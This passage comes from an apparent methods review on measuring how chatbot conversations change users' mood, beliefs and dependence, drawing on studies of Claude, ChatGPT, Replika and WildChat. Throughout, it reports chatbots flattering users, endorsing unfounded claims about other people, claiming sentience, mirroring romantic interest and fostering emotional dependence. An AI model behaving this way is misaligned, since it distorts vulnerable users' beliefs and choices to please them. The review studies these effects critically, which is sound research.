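Fu and colleagues found that people who left prematurely had nearly ten times the odds of being in the group that deteriorated rather than the group that dipped and recovered. They counted leaving as premature if the person neither said they were going nor agreed with the counsellor to stop. Some of this link may arise because people who leave abruptly don't write a closing thanks, so the end of their session looks more negative than that of someone who felt equally bad but thanked the counsellor.

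People may also stay because they feel better. *AI-Enabled, Text-Based Health Coaching and Navigation for Employees to Support Health Outcomes*, a study of the commercial coaching service Sibly, reports that sentiment rose in 57 per cent of 1,540 conversations and that longer conversations were associated with a more positive shift. It acknowledges that talking longer may make people feel better, or that people who feel better may keep talking.

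A plot of average sentiment at each message can rise even when no individual's sentiment changes. If half of all conversations stay at −0.4 and end after four messages, while the other half stay at 0 for twelve, the plotted average is −0.2 for the first four messages and 0 from the fifth. The solution is to draw a separate line for each conversation length, such as eight or twelve user messages. Anthropic's measure avoids this particular error because it compares the start and end of the same conversation.

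The researcher can correct for people leaving early by estimating, from the earlier messages, how likely each conversation was to reach the sixth message. She then gives more weight to the conversations that reached it despite being unlikely to. In the example, 80 per cent of the improving users stayed, so each one who stayed counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 conversations. Only 40 per cent of the worsening users stayed, so each one who stayed counts as 2.5. The weighted totals are 500 and 500, and the average change is zero again.

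This works only if the text gives some warning. A user who leaves because she finds the assistant useless, but doesn't say so, may look the same as one who is called to dinner. The researcher should therefore also report how badly the missing conversations would need to have gone to cancel the result. Here the rise disappears if the 400 who left would have ended 0.1 lower on average, which is not an extreme assumption.

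Excluding people who leave after two messages can also make the assistant look less helpful than it was, because some of them leave once they have what they came for.

### Users pick up the assistant's words

People in conversation often adopt each other's vocabulary. Althoff and colleagues found that texters were more likely to be positive, talk about the future and consider other people when their counsellors brought these things up. The psychotherapy analysis that Fu and colleagues cite found that clients and therapists seemed to mirror each other's sentiment.

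A chatbot that is usually more cheerful than its users could pull their wording upwards in the same way. If a user starts at −0.4, the assistant stays at +0.4, and each exchange closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the user's score after five exchanges is

0.4 − 0.8 × 0.9⁵ = −0.07.

That is a rise of 0.33, and it could come entirely from her choice of words. The woman might write that her brother "was probably under a lot of pressure" because the assistant has just used the phrase, while privately she thinks he was being cruel.

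In the trial by Ye and colleagues, students' wording improved on average on every day with data, but their mood improved on only about two thirds of the days. Borrowed language may help explain the gap. The structured chatbot picked a skill, set up a practice situation, guided the student through it and gave feedback. By the end, students may have been writing the sort of sentences the exercise called for.

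A researcher can look for mirroring in a log by checking whether the assistant's tone in one message predicts the user's tone in the next, after controlling for the user's earlier tone. She can also remove phrases that the assistant used first and rate the rest. Neither test is conclusive, because a counsellor may start talking about the future when the texter already sounds ready for it, and a person who adopts a kinder description of her brother may come to believe it. A better test would be to randomly assign people cheerful or neutral versions of the same advice and ask them how they feel. If the cheerful version changes their messages but not their answers, it has changed only how they write.

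### Human conversations show a similar rise

Sentiment also rises in conversations without a chatbot. It rises at the two crisis services, and *Use of Digital Peer Support for Employee Well-Being* reports the same for Supportiv, a commercial service where people support one another in moderated group chats. Scores for loneliness, sadness, stress, anxiety, depression, despair and helplessness all fell over a session.

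Tone may improve during a supportive conversation because talking to almost anyone helps, or because these conversations start with a problem and end with thanks, whoever is listening. The Lifeline study favours the first explanation. It treats the fall in negative language as support for its method, because other research shows that helplines reduce distress. But Althoff and colleagues found that tone also improved among people who felt no better, so detecting an improvement is weak evidence that a method works.

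Human services are still useful as a benchmark. If sentiment rises by 0.10 with a chatbot and by 0.10 with trained counsellors, the rise is not evidence that the chatbot does anything unusual. A fair comparison would match people on the problem they brought and how unhappy they sounded at first, because crisis lines receive much more serious problems than Claude usually does. It would also use the same classifier on both sets of conversations.

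### How closely text follows feeling

These problems would matter less if the sentiment of a message closely followed what its writer reported feeling. Several studies have compared the two repeatedly in the same people.

The older studies tested programs that count emotion words. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, compared young adults' Facebook posts with their reports of how they felt throughout the day. In *The Language of Well-Being*, 185 students spent a week wearing a device that recorded short stretches of their speech, and reported their emotions four times a day. In both studies, people also judged the posts or recorded speech.

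Language models have since replaced the word lists. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), 108 adults recorded a one-minute diary each day, about 15 per person. Six models rated the transcripts for signs of psychological problems, and the participants rated themselves on the same day. *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees* (Hayashi, Ito and colleagues, 2026) compared 652 short diary entries from 11 workers at a Japanese electronics company with the workers' daily happiness scores.

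The table shows how well the ratings followed each person's own ups and downs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

| Study | What judged the text or speech | Agreement with reported feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Kross and colleagues | Word counts | No reliable link |
| Kross and colleagues | Human judges | A consistent link |
| *The Language of Well-Being* | Word counts | No significant link |
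| *The Language of Well-Being* | People listening to the recordings | 0.37 for positive emotion, 0.16 for negative |
| Ringwald and colleagues | Six language models, averaged | 0.28 on average, 0.43 for negative feelings |
| Hayashi and colleagues | One small language model | From −0.05 to 0.81, depending on the person |

Human judges and language models evidently pick up something that word counts miss, but their ratings agree only modestly with people's own reports of how they feel. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.43 means that when someone's diary sounds unhappier on Tuesday than on Monday, there is about a 64 per cent chance that she also reported feeling worse on Tuesday, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The participants in the study by Ringwald and colleagues had been asked to describe how they felt, but many people who write to a chatbot never describe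 their feelings.

Averaging over many people won't remove the effects of thanks, early departures and borrowed phrases, because these tend to push the average in one direction. Large samples can even make a misleading relationship statistically significant. In simulations, Kross and colleagues found that with enough observations word counts became significantly related to reported feelings, but in three of six models the relationship was in the wrong direction.

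The Japanese study also shows that the classifier is not equally accurate for everyone. Its estimates from workers' diaries had a correlation of 0.40 or more with their reported happiness for nine of the 11 workers. One worker reported a happiness of exactly 8 every time, while the estimates varied. Another, whose correlation was slightly negative, often used the expression "A nice day that...". A chatbot user who ends every chat with "you're a star" would cause the same problem.

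In *The Language of Well-Being*, students talked more when they felt better, and they were happier in the moments with enough speech to analyse than over the week as a whole. A chat log may similarly make someone seem happier than they were, because it contains nothing from the evenings when they felt too low to type.

Results from one kind of rater don't necessarily apply to another. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* compared a language model's scores with word counts on the same diary texts. The two measures correlated at 0.63 for positive emotion, 0.38 for negative emotion and only 0.08 for anxiety. The crisis-line analysis by Althoff and colleagues used word lists, so a language model might find a smaller or larger rise among the people who felt no better. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, although the researchers made the data available.

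None of these studies measured a change over the ten minutes or so that a chat may last. Researchers could repeat the before-and-after mood ratings from the trial by Ye and colleagues with a few hundred users, and compare each person's change in mood with the change in their wording. In *From Affect to Values*, text-based scores for 230 people correlated at just 0.18 with the positive feelings and 0.26 with the negative feelings that they typically had over a month. Those correlations describe differences between people, so they don't show how well the scores would track changes in one person.

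### Harm can hide in the same places

The same effects that make an assistant look better than it was can also hide that it made someone worse. The man who started at −0.4 was expected to rise by 0.2. If he is still at −0.4 when he leaves, his score shows no change, but the conversation may have kept him upset when he would otherwise have calmed down. A polite goodbye can cancel a one-step drop in the score. The people with the worst experience may have left before the sixth message, so they don't appear in the results.

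Tone can be especially misleading when a user borrows the assistant's words. If the assistant describes the brother's behaviour as "a pattern of emotional manipulation", the woman may replace her angry language with this calmer phrase. A classifier could then change her label from "negative" to "neutral" just as she has become more certain of something she has no good evidence for.

A flawed measure can still be useful for comparing groups if the flaw affects each group equally. If thanks and changes of subject add 0.08 to every group's score, and sentiment rises by 0.12 in one group of users and 0.09 in another, neither effect explains the 0.03 difference. The same applies when comparing two versions of a model. But the groups have to be equally polite, start with equally low sentiment and leave equally often. Users will probably thank a new version more often than the old one if it ends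 its replies with "Did that help?"

Differences between groups can also suggest what a service should investigate. At Open Up, people who reported suicidal thoughts before the session had 1.28 times the odds of being in the group that deteriorated rather than the one that recovered. For people who came about family problems, the odds were about 1.56 times those of people with other concerns, depending on the comparison category. These labels don't establish that such people left feeling worse, but they give the service a reason to ask them.

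## Detecting changes of belief

A sentiment classifier can rate almost any message, because one without emotion counts as neutral, but a belief classifier often has no belief to rate. For example, the woman who quarrelled with her brother may tell a chatbot what he said, how she feels and what she wants to write back, without ever saying what she thinks his motives were.

People seldom state their views at the start of a chat. If a user writes in her tenth message that her mother took her brother's side, she may have just come to believe it, or she may have believed it all week without mentioning it. Agreement is ambiguous too, since "That makes sense" can mark a change of mind or a wish to move on. A question like "So he did it on purpose?" may express a belief or just test what the assistant will say.

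Some changes of mind are also improvements, so a classifier that treats every shift as undue influence would penalise the assistant for being informative.

### Coding a single conversation

A researcher can deal with most of these problems by coding one claim at a time.

1. Find something the user says that could be true or false, and write it out as a full sentence. "Her brother humiliated her on purpose" will do, but "her brother" will not.
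2. Rate the user's last statement about the claim before the assistant takes a position on it. A simple scale runs from −3 (sure it is false) to +3 (sure it is true), with 0 for someone who says she doesn't know. If she has said nothing, the entry is "not stated". Entering 0 instead would turn every late disclosure into a change of mind.
3. Rate her last statement about the claim in the same way. As far as the wording allows, the rater should not know which statement came first.
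4. Record the assistant's position and whether it is correct, wrong, disputed or impossible to check. Someone with access to outside sources should judge this, because a rater who shares the assistant's mistake will record the mistake as a correction.
5. Choose one of four codes. In a *correction*, the user moves towards a position that good evidence supports. In *persuasion*, she moves towards one that is wrong, disputed or impossible to check. In *reinforcement*, she already leaned the assistant's way and becomes surer. In *compliance*, she agrees or does as the assistant suggests without saying what she believes.

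Suppose the woman says that her brother called her selfish and that she is fairly sure he wanted to humiliate her. Their mother kept quiet, but the woman writes, "I don't think Mum agreed with him." She adds that he will get the house anyway, because he is the eldest and their mother, a widow, has no will. The assistant replies that people plan remarks like that, and that their mother sided with him by keeping quiet. It also says that under English law a widow's children would share the estate equally. She asks whether he might just have been worried about money. The assistant says that money worries wouldn't explain why he did it in front of everyone, and advises her to wait until morning to ring him. "Oh, I really thought he'd get the house," she writes. "And you're right, he planned it. Maybe Mum was on his side after all. Ok, I'll wait."

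| Claim | Before | After | Assistant's position | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He humiliated her on purpose | +2 | +3 | Agrees; impossible to check | Reinforcement |
| Their mother sided with him | −1 | +1 | Agrees; impossible to check | Persuasion |
| He would inherit the whole house | +2 | −2 | Disagrees; correct | Correction |
| It is better to wait until morning | Not stated | Not stated | Agrees; a matter of judgment | Compliance |

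The biggest shift is harmless, but the sentence about their mother contains one that might damage a family, and a sentiment classifier would probably rate that sentence neutral. Her question about money does not get its own code because she was only trying out an explanation.

Whether a reply counts as correction or persuasion depends on its accuracy, which is hard to judge from its style. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the factual richness of a model's replies changed minds more than personalisation or a larger model did. A misleading argument may therefore look just like a helpful explanation. It may even contain only true statements if the assistant omits those that point the other way, so whoever judges accuracy has to consider omissions too.

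A study can measure a change of belief only if the user states a claim before the assistant addresses it and returns to the claim afterwards. Most conversations will not meet both conditions. If 1,200 of 10,000 conversations meet the first and 300 of those also meet the second, the study can measure change in only 3 per cent of conversations. People who argue with a chatbot probably differ from those who read its answer and leave, so researchers should publish this percentage with their results.

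### Rating 1.5 million conversations for risk

Sharma and colleagues rated how far a conversation *could* distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions, so they did not need the missing record of what the person believed at the start.

Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant endorses or supplies false or unfounded claims. These include confident statements about what another person thinks or intends, such as telling the woman that her brother planned his remark. Value-judgment distortion potential arises when a user hands moral judgments to the assistant, such as by asking it who was in the wrong. It does not arise when the assistant merely supports a judgment the user has already made. Action distortion potential arises when users let the assistant make personal decisions or write personal messages for them.

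Each kind has four levels. For reality distortion, at the "none" level, the assistant gives accurate information and admits uncertainty. At the mild level, it lets small errors pass. At the moderate level, it endorses questionable beliefs repeatedly, or once when the stakes are high, such as in a decision about cancer treatment. At the severe level, it confirms delusions or makes things up, and the user hardly objects.

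Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes what she believes about her own body, which creates a risk of disempowerment. How the doctor uses that power determines whether the risk is *actualised*. Likewise, a conversation with high potential for disempowerment may do no harm if the user ignores what the assistant said.

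They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week of consumer traffic on Claude.ai in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that were clearly technical, factual or malicious, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated those for the three kinds of potential and for four circumstances that might make distortion more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. Clio then grouped summaries of the conversations.

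Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe user vulnerability. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

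The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent for society and culture and for health and wellness. Software development made up about 40 per cent of the traffic and had a rate below 1 per cent. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how many people use Claude to write code, and a company whose users mainly want companionship should expect a much higher average.

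Claude most often endorsed what the user already seemed to believe, and seldom invented facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Users typically asked for the endorsement and built on it, and in most groups of such conversations the distortion grew as the chat went on. The pattern was steadier for value judgments, where users asked for one verdict after another on the same situation.

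Under the four codes, this looks much more like reinforcement than persuasion. The harm would be hard to detect by subtracting one belief rating from another, because many of these users would start at +2 or +3 and have little room to rise, even as they added new beliefs to the old one.

#### How good the ratings were

One person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with Claude Opus 4.5's. The model chose the same level 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy, because on a four-level scale a program that always answered "mild" would be more than one level out only when the right answer was "severe". The test had only one labeller, so it can't show how often two people would have agreed.

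The 50 conversations came from user feedback and included additional severe cases, so they are a poor guide to the rate of false alarms in ordinary traffic. That rate matters a great deal for a pattern this rare. The first filter also missed some cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12 per cent of those in which the full classifiers found moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not high-precision estimates.

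Another weakness is that Claude judged the accuracy of Claude's statements. If both models share a misconception, the classifier will record it as good information.

### Signs that a distortion took hold

For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that it had been realised. Their instructions for beliefs are useful for coding conversations because they separate engagement from conviction. "I'm convinced now" counts as a change of belief, and so does a statement that the user has already acted on the belief, but "that makes sense", "good point" and "I'll think about that" do not. The belief must also be false or unfounded, and the model must answer "unknown" when in doubt. The woman's "you're right, he planned it" may or may not count, depending on whether the model treats a belief that nobody can check as unfounded.

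Actualised reality distortion appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720) and actualised action distortion in 0.018 per cent (about 270). Some users had adopted conspiracy theories and then cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most still believed the theories afterwards. Others had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives and regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

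The study can count a false belief as actualised while the user is still delighted with it, but it counts an action or a value judgment only if the user also expresses regret or disowns it. The figures therefore exclude anyone whose values shifted and who is content with the result, so it is unsurprising that the study found no actualised value-judgment distortion in this sample.

Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably a lower bound, since many people never come back to report what happened. This is reasonable if few of the detections are false. However, they adjusted these prompts on only a handful of real examples, and argue that a classifier that flagged too many conversations would have made many obvious mistakes. The groups they analysed for moderate or severe reality distortion potential contain about 7,200 conversations. If the model had wrongly marked 5 per cent of those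 as actualised, 360 of its detections would be false, which is half the total.

### The rise in users' feedback

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the conversation up to that point for longer. They sampled about 43,000 of these conversations for each month from October 2024 to October 2025 and fewer for November, for a total of 563,612.

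All three kinds of distortion potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. By November, mild reality distortion potential had reached about 5 per cent of rated conversations, and moderate vulnerability about 4 per cent. Signs of actualised reality distortion rose to about 1 per cent by August, then partly declined.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any model. It built up over several months, whereas a change in the model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Personal subjects also made up a growing share of the feedback, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to click the feedback buttons.

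Better models alone could produce such a rise. Suppose that, of 1,000 rated conversations, 30 have distortion potential, a rate of 3 per cent, and 300 others are complaints about broken code. If a new model fixes most of the coding problems and only 100 complaints remain, the total falls to 800 and the same 30 conversations make up 3.75 per cent of it, although nobody's beliefs are at greater risk.

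Sharma and colleagues also checked whether subjects became more popular in months when their rates of distortion potential were higher. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and psychology and −0.92 for software development. These correlations are weak evidence of what users want, because any two quantities that both rise fairly steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated.

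### Whether people like it

Of all ratings, 79.8 per cent were thumbs up. The rate was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, for each of the three kinds, and the pattern was similar across subjects. It was also higher where users had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average for actualised distortions of action and value judgment, but the definitions of both require the user to express regret.

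The comparison pools all the months, which may account for part of the gap. The share of thumbs up rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.6 per cent in November 2025, while distortion potential also became more common. Suppose 2 per cent of conversations have distortion potential in a first period with 76 per cent approval, and 4 per cent in an equally large second period with 83 per cent approval. Even if distortion potential has no effect on users' ratings, the flagged conversations will average 80.7 per cent approval, against 79.5 per cent overall. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this effect.

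Users also rated only the answers they received. Someone who gave a thumbs up to flattering advice might have liked frank advice better. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the result may reveal a conflict between what people enjoy now and what is good for them later, but they allow that many people may simply want to defer to someone.

To see whether training would favour such answers, they tested a *preference model*, a program that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Developers use these scores to train assistants. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that tempted the assistant to distort something, and kept the 360 that most often drew a distorting answer from a model instructed to give one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of the 360, without those instructions. The researchers had the preference model choose the best answer from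 larger and larger sets of these answers. If it favoured distortion, the share of distorting answers among its choices would rise as the sets grew.

The share did not change substantially. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not encourage distortion as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest, but it didn't discourage it either.

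The labels in this test are debatable. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten all day asks Claude to "just decide for me". Both answers tell the user to eat and then return to work. The grader labeled the answer that gave direct orders disempowering and the one that added "you know your body" acceptable. The preference model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139, and many people would probably also prefer the first. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader sometimes gave identical advice different labels because of such phrases, so the test may partly measure a preference for brevity.

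### Donated chats from people who came to harm

Researchers who can read the conversations are more likely to see what someone believed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They or their families donated 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers read samples of the logs, defined 28 message features, and had the language model Gemini 3 Flash label every message, using the three preceding messages as context.

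The model marked 15.5 per cent of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages as claiming or hinting at sentience. Nine people had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as theories of faster-than-light travel. In all 19 logs, the user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

Unlike a single conversation, a long log can include the starting point of a change in belief. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Analyzing only an early or a late conversation would have missed the change from fiction to settled belief. For some participants, there was also evidence from outside the chats, because journalists had investigated the events and the researchers interviewed many of the same people for a separate study.

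The labels were less reliable than those for simple emotional cues. On 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters at a kappa of 0.566, and the raters agreed with one another at 0.613. For the label "misrepresents its abilities", the model's kappa was only 0.08. Two researchers read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent.

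The order of messages offers some hints about influence. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same. When either expressed such interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

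The researchers recruited people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion, so the study can't show how common such cases are or which features distinguish them from ordinary heavy use. Flattery appeared in most of the chatbots' messages (the paper reports over 70 per cent in one place and over 80 in another), but without a comparison group it is unclear whether this is more than other users get. The researchers advise against using their labels to identify delusional users, and recommend them for broad statistics or for selecting messages for people to read.

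### Opinions in WildChat

If chatbots pull many people towards the same views, the effect might be visible in a large collection of chat logs even when no individual's beliefs are. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users over about a year.

Their theory is that models learn opinions from users and users learn them back from models, and that each side mistakes the echo for independent evidence. In their mathematical version, one model exchanges views with N − 1 users. The model gives each user's view a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's view a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group settles on a false belief if

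(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, any weights above 0.1 are enough. Real people can also check facts elsewhere, which the formula leaves out.

Qiu and colleagues had a language model extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad themes near the root. They concentrated on the 2.5 per cent most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. Let T be the number of concepts in the tree and R the average of T divided by the size of that branch. Then

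diversity = 1 − log R / log T.

Diversity is 1 when every pair of concepts has only the root in common (R = 1) and 0 when all the concepts are identical (R = T). In a tree of a million concepts, an average R of 1,000 gives a diversity of 0.5.

Over the year, diversity on moral, political and religious subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The evidence was more consistent around the three dates when WildChat switched to a newer model version, with the trend on the main measure turning downward each time. Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for differences between them. All six versions of this analysis pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

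The measure captures what people write about, which may have little to do with what they believe. If a news story leads thousands of users to ask about abortion, half of them for and half against, diversity falls even though nobody has changed their mind. If all of them then switch to the same side, the score may not change. The researchers chose the update dates because most other influences change gradually, but they say they don't yet know why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary.

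They rated beliefs more directly in a simulation. A hundred copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion, repeatedly consulted another copy that could see everyone's views. GPT-4.1 rated each opinion from 0 to 1, and on all four topics the group ended near one of the extremes. The rating was easy because the simulated people wrote out their beliefs in every round. To do something similar with WildChat, a researcher would have to find people who took a position on the same claim more than once, but most of its users appear in only one or two conversations.

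### Testing a belief classifier on persuasion experiments

The best check on a belief classifier is what people say they believe when asked directly. In persuasion experiments, participants rate their agreement with a claim, for example from 0 to 100, discuss it with a person or a chatbot, and rate it again. A researcher could have the classifier estimate each person's change from the transcript alone, then compare that estimate with the change in their ratings.

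*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts had chosen their topics, researched and practised for hours, and been offered £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts were as persuasive as an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

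Suppose 1,000 people rate their belief before and after a conversation, and 300 of them change their rating by at least 10 points. The classifier flags 200 conversations, including 120 from those 300 people. Its precision is 60 per cent and its sensitivity 40 per cent. The 80 false alarms would include people who agreed out of politeness, and the 180 missed cases would include people who changed their minds without saying so. Reading the transcripts without the ratings could not separate these groups.

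The classifier should also have to beat a very simple baseline. If the chatbot always argues for the claim and people move by 8 points on average, a program that ignores the transcript and always predicts 8 will get the average exactly right. The classifier should therefore be tested on whether it can distinguish people who moved a lot from people who heard the same argument and didn't move at all.

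A classifier can't perfectly predict measured changes of belief, because people give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, even if nothing has happened in between. Researchers can measure this variation by having a control group answer twice without a relevant conversation. If half of the variance in the measured changes is noise of this kind, even a classifier that estimated every true change exactly would produce estimates that correlate with the measured changes at only √0.5, or about 0.71.

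A classifier will probably do better in an experiment than on ordinary chats, because participants who have just rated a claim and know they are there to discuss it are likely to say what they think. To imitate real conversations, researchers can delete the participants' opening statements of opinion and measure how far accuracy falls. They should also test conversations with human and AI persuaders separately. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage lay in the quantity of information it gave, so a classifier could score well by treating long, fact-filled replies as a sign of persuasion, without using anything the user wrote.

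## Following the same people for weeks

Most persuasion experiments ask people what they believe straight after the conversation. Researchers can use those answers to check whether a classifier has read a change correctly, but not whether the change lasts. To find that out, they have to measure the change during the conversation and question the same person again weeks later.

Nobody appears to have published such a test of chatbot users' tone. Some studies have collected much of the data needed for one, and a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab probably has enough.

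### Relief alongside growing dependence

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her brother begins talking to a chatbot whenever her family upsets her. She has two such conversations in the first week and seven in the fourth. Each starts at −0.5 on Anthropic's scale and ends at 0, so her average sentiment trajectory is +0.5 in both weeks. That average is consistent with very different outcomes. By the fourth week she may have stopped ringing the friend she used to confide in, possibly because a chatbot that calms her in ten minutes gives her less reason to try anything slower. Or she may be writing more often because she is working out how to make peace, and be much happier by the summer.

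A flat trajectory is also hard to interpret. A man who asks a chatbot to settle every small decision, from what to cook to how to answer his manager, may write in a neutral tone throughout. His score stays at zero even if, after a month, he can no longer decide anything without asking. Someone else may end a conversation as worried as he started, but with a plan to see a doctor that helps him a lot.

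Dependence may become visible only when the chatbot changes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues labelled 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app. They compared posts from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, and in August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

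The team compared posts rather than following the same people over time, and upset people have more reason to post, so these figures can't show how many users suffered. But they are a good reason to ask people in a follow-up how they would feel about losing access, because it would have been hard to predict from pleasant conversations in January 2023 how some Replika users would feel in February.

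### OpenAI's heavy users over three months

The platform study by Phang and colleagues is the largest attempt so far to follow chatbot users' emotional language. It used about 36 million automated classifications of more than 3 million conversations. Heavy users of voice mode triggered every classifier more often than the random comparison group, and some classifiers more than twice as often.

Emotional use was concentrated among a small share of heavy users. For most cues, most heavy users showed the cue in less than about 1 per cent of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. If one user in a hundred became much more attached to ChatGPT over three months, the average would hardly move, so a study of change has to look at individuals.

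In mid-November 2024, OpenAI also showed users in both groups a pop-up survey of 11 questions. It received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from the comparison group. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Only a minority in either group called ChatGPT a friend or found it more comfortable than talking face to face, though heavy users were slightly more likely to do so. Heavy users were also slightly more likely to say that they would be upset if its voice or personality changed. People chose whether to answer. Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, but the pop-up appeared only on the website, so the survey missed anyone who used ChatGPT only on a phone.

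Only about 400 people had both answered the survey and held enough of their conversations in English for OpenAI to analyse. Among them, users who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered more of the classifiers. This connects the labels with what people say about themselves. But OpenAI ran the survey only once, so the result compares different people and cannot show whether anyone's feelings changed, or whether a change in their language came first.

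#### Reading the trend lines

Phang and colleagues used the labels to measure change over time. For each user, they calculated the daily share of conversations that contained a given cue and fitted a straight line through those shares. A positive slope means the cue became more common. They did this only for people who had used voice mode on at least 14 days, which was roughly half of the heavy users. Most of the lines were flat or falling, and a minority rose.

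The falling lines may partly reflect how OpenAI selected users for the study. It added them on days of very heavy use, so some of the lines would fall afterwards through regression to the mean. Phang and colleagues warn that this selection method may bias what they observed.

Chance can also produce steep lines. If a user has one conversation a day for 14 days, with a constant 20 per cent chance of a cue in each, the standard deviation of her line's total rise or fall is about 34 percentage points, so roughly one such user in six would appear to rise by more than that. With 90 days of data, the standard deviation drops to about 14 points. Some of the rising minority were therefore probably people with short records and a few cues near the end. A researcher can check this by fitting the line to the first half of each record and seeing whether the same people keep rising in the second half.

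Even a real trend can have several explanations. A user who seeks support less often over time may feel better, have found a person to talk to, or have concluded that ChatGPT doesn't help.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In the trial with MIT, researchers asked people directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,539 Americans enrolled and 981 completed the trial. Each participant received a ChatGPT account and, for 28 days, a daily reminder to use it for at least five minutes.

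The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three kinds of chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used only text, a voice with a formal personality, or a voice with a lively, expressive one. Participants talked about whatever they liked, a personal topic such as what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one such as how to reduce waste at home.

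Participants answered questions on four outcomes every week. The last column of the table shows how much higher or lower people scored at the end if their daily time with the chatbot was one standard deviation above average, after adjusting for their starting scores.

| Outcome | Scale | What the questions cover | Difference with more use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Feeling left out, lacking companionship | +0.03 |
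| Socialising | 0 to 5 | How many relatives and friends they see, confide in and could ask for help | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | Needing the chatbot, being unable to bear losing it | +0.11 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | Losing sleep, neglecting tasks, failing to cut down | +0.04 |

These differences are small, and dependence stands out. The average participant spent only 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot and scored 1.45 for dependence after the first week, near the bottom of the scale. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten groups by total use, the heaviest users showed significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence and problematic use. The trial may also understate how much dependence grew, because researchers first measured it after a week of use, so the starting score includes any attachment that formed in the first few days.

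Across all participants, loneliness and socialising each fell by about 0.02 points a week. This looks like the pattern in the invented example, with people feeling better while they see less of each other. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

#### Which differences are solid

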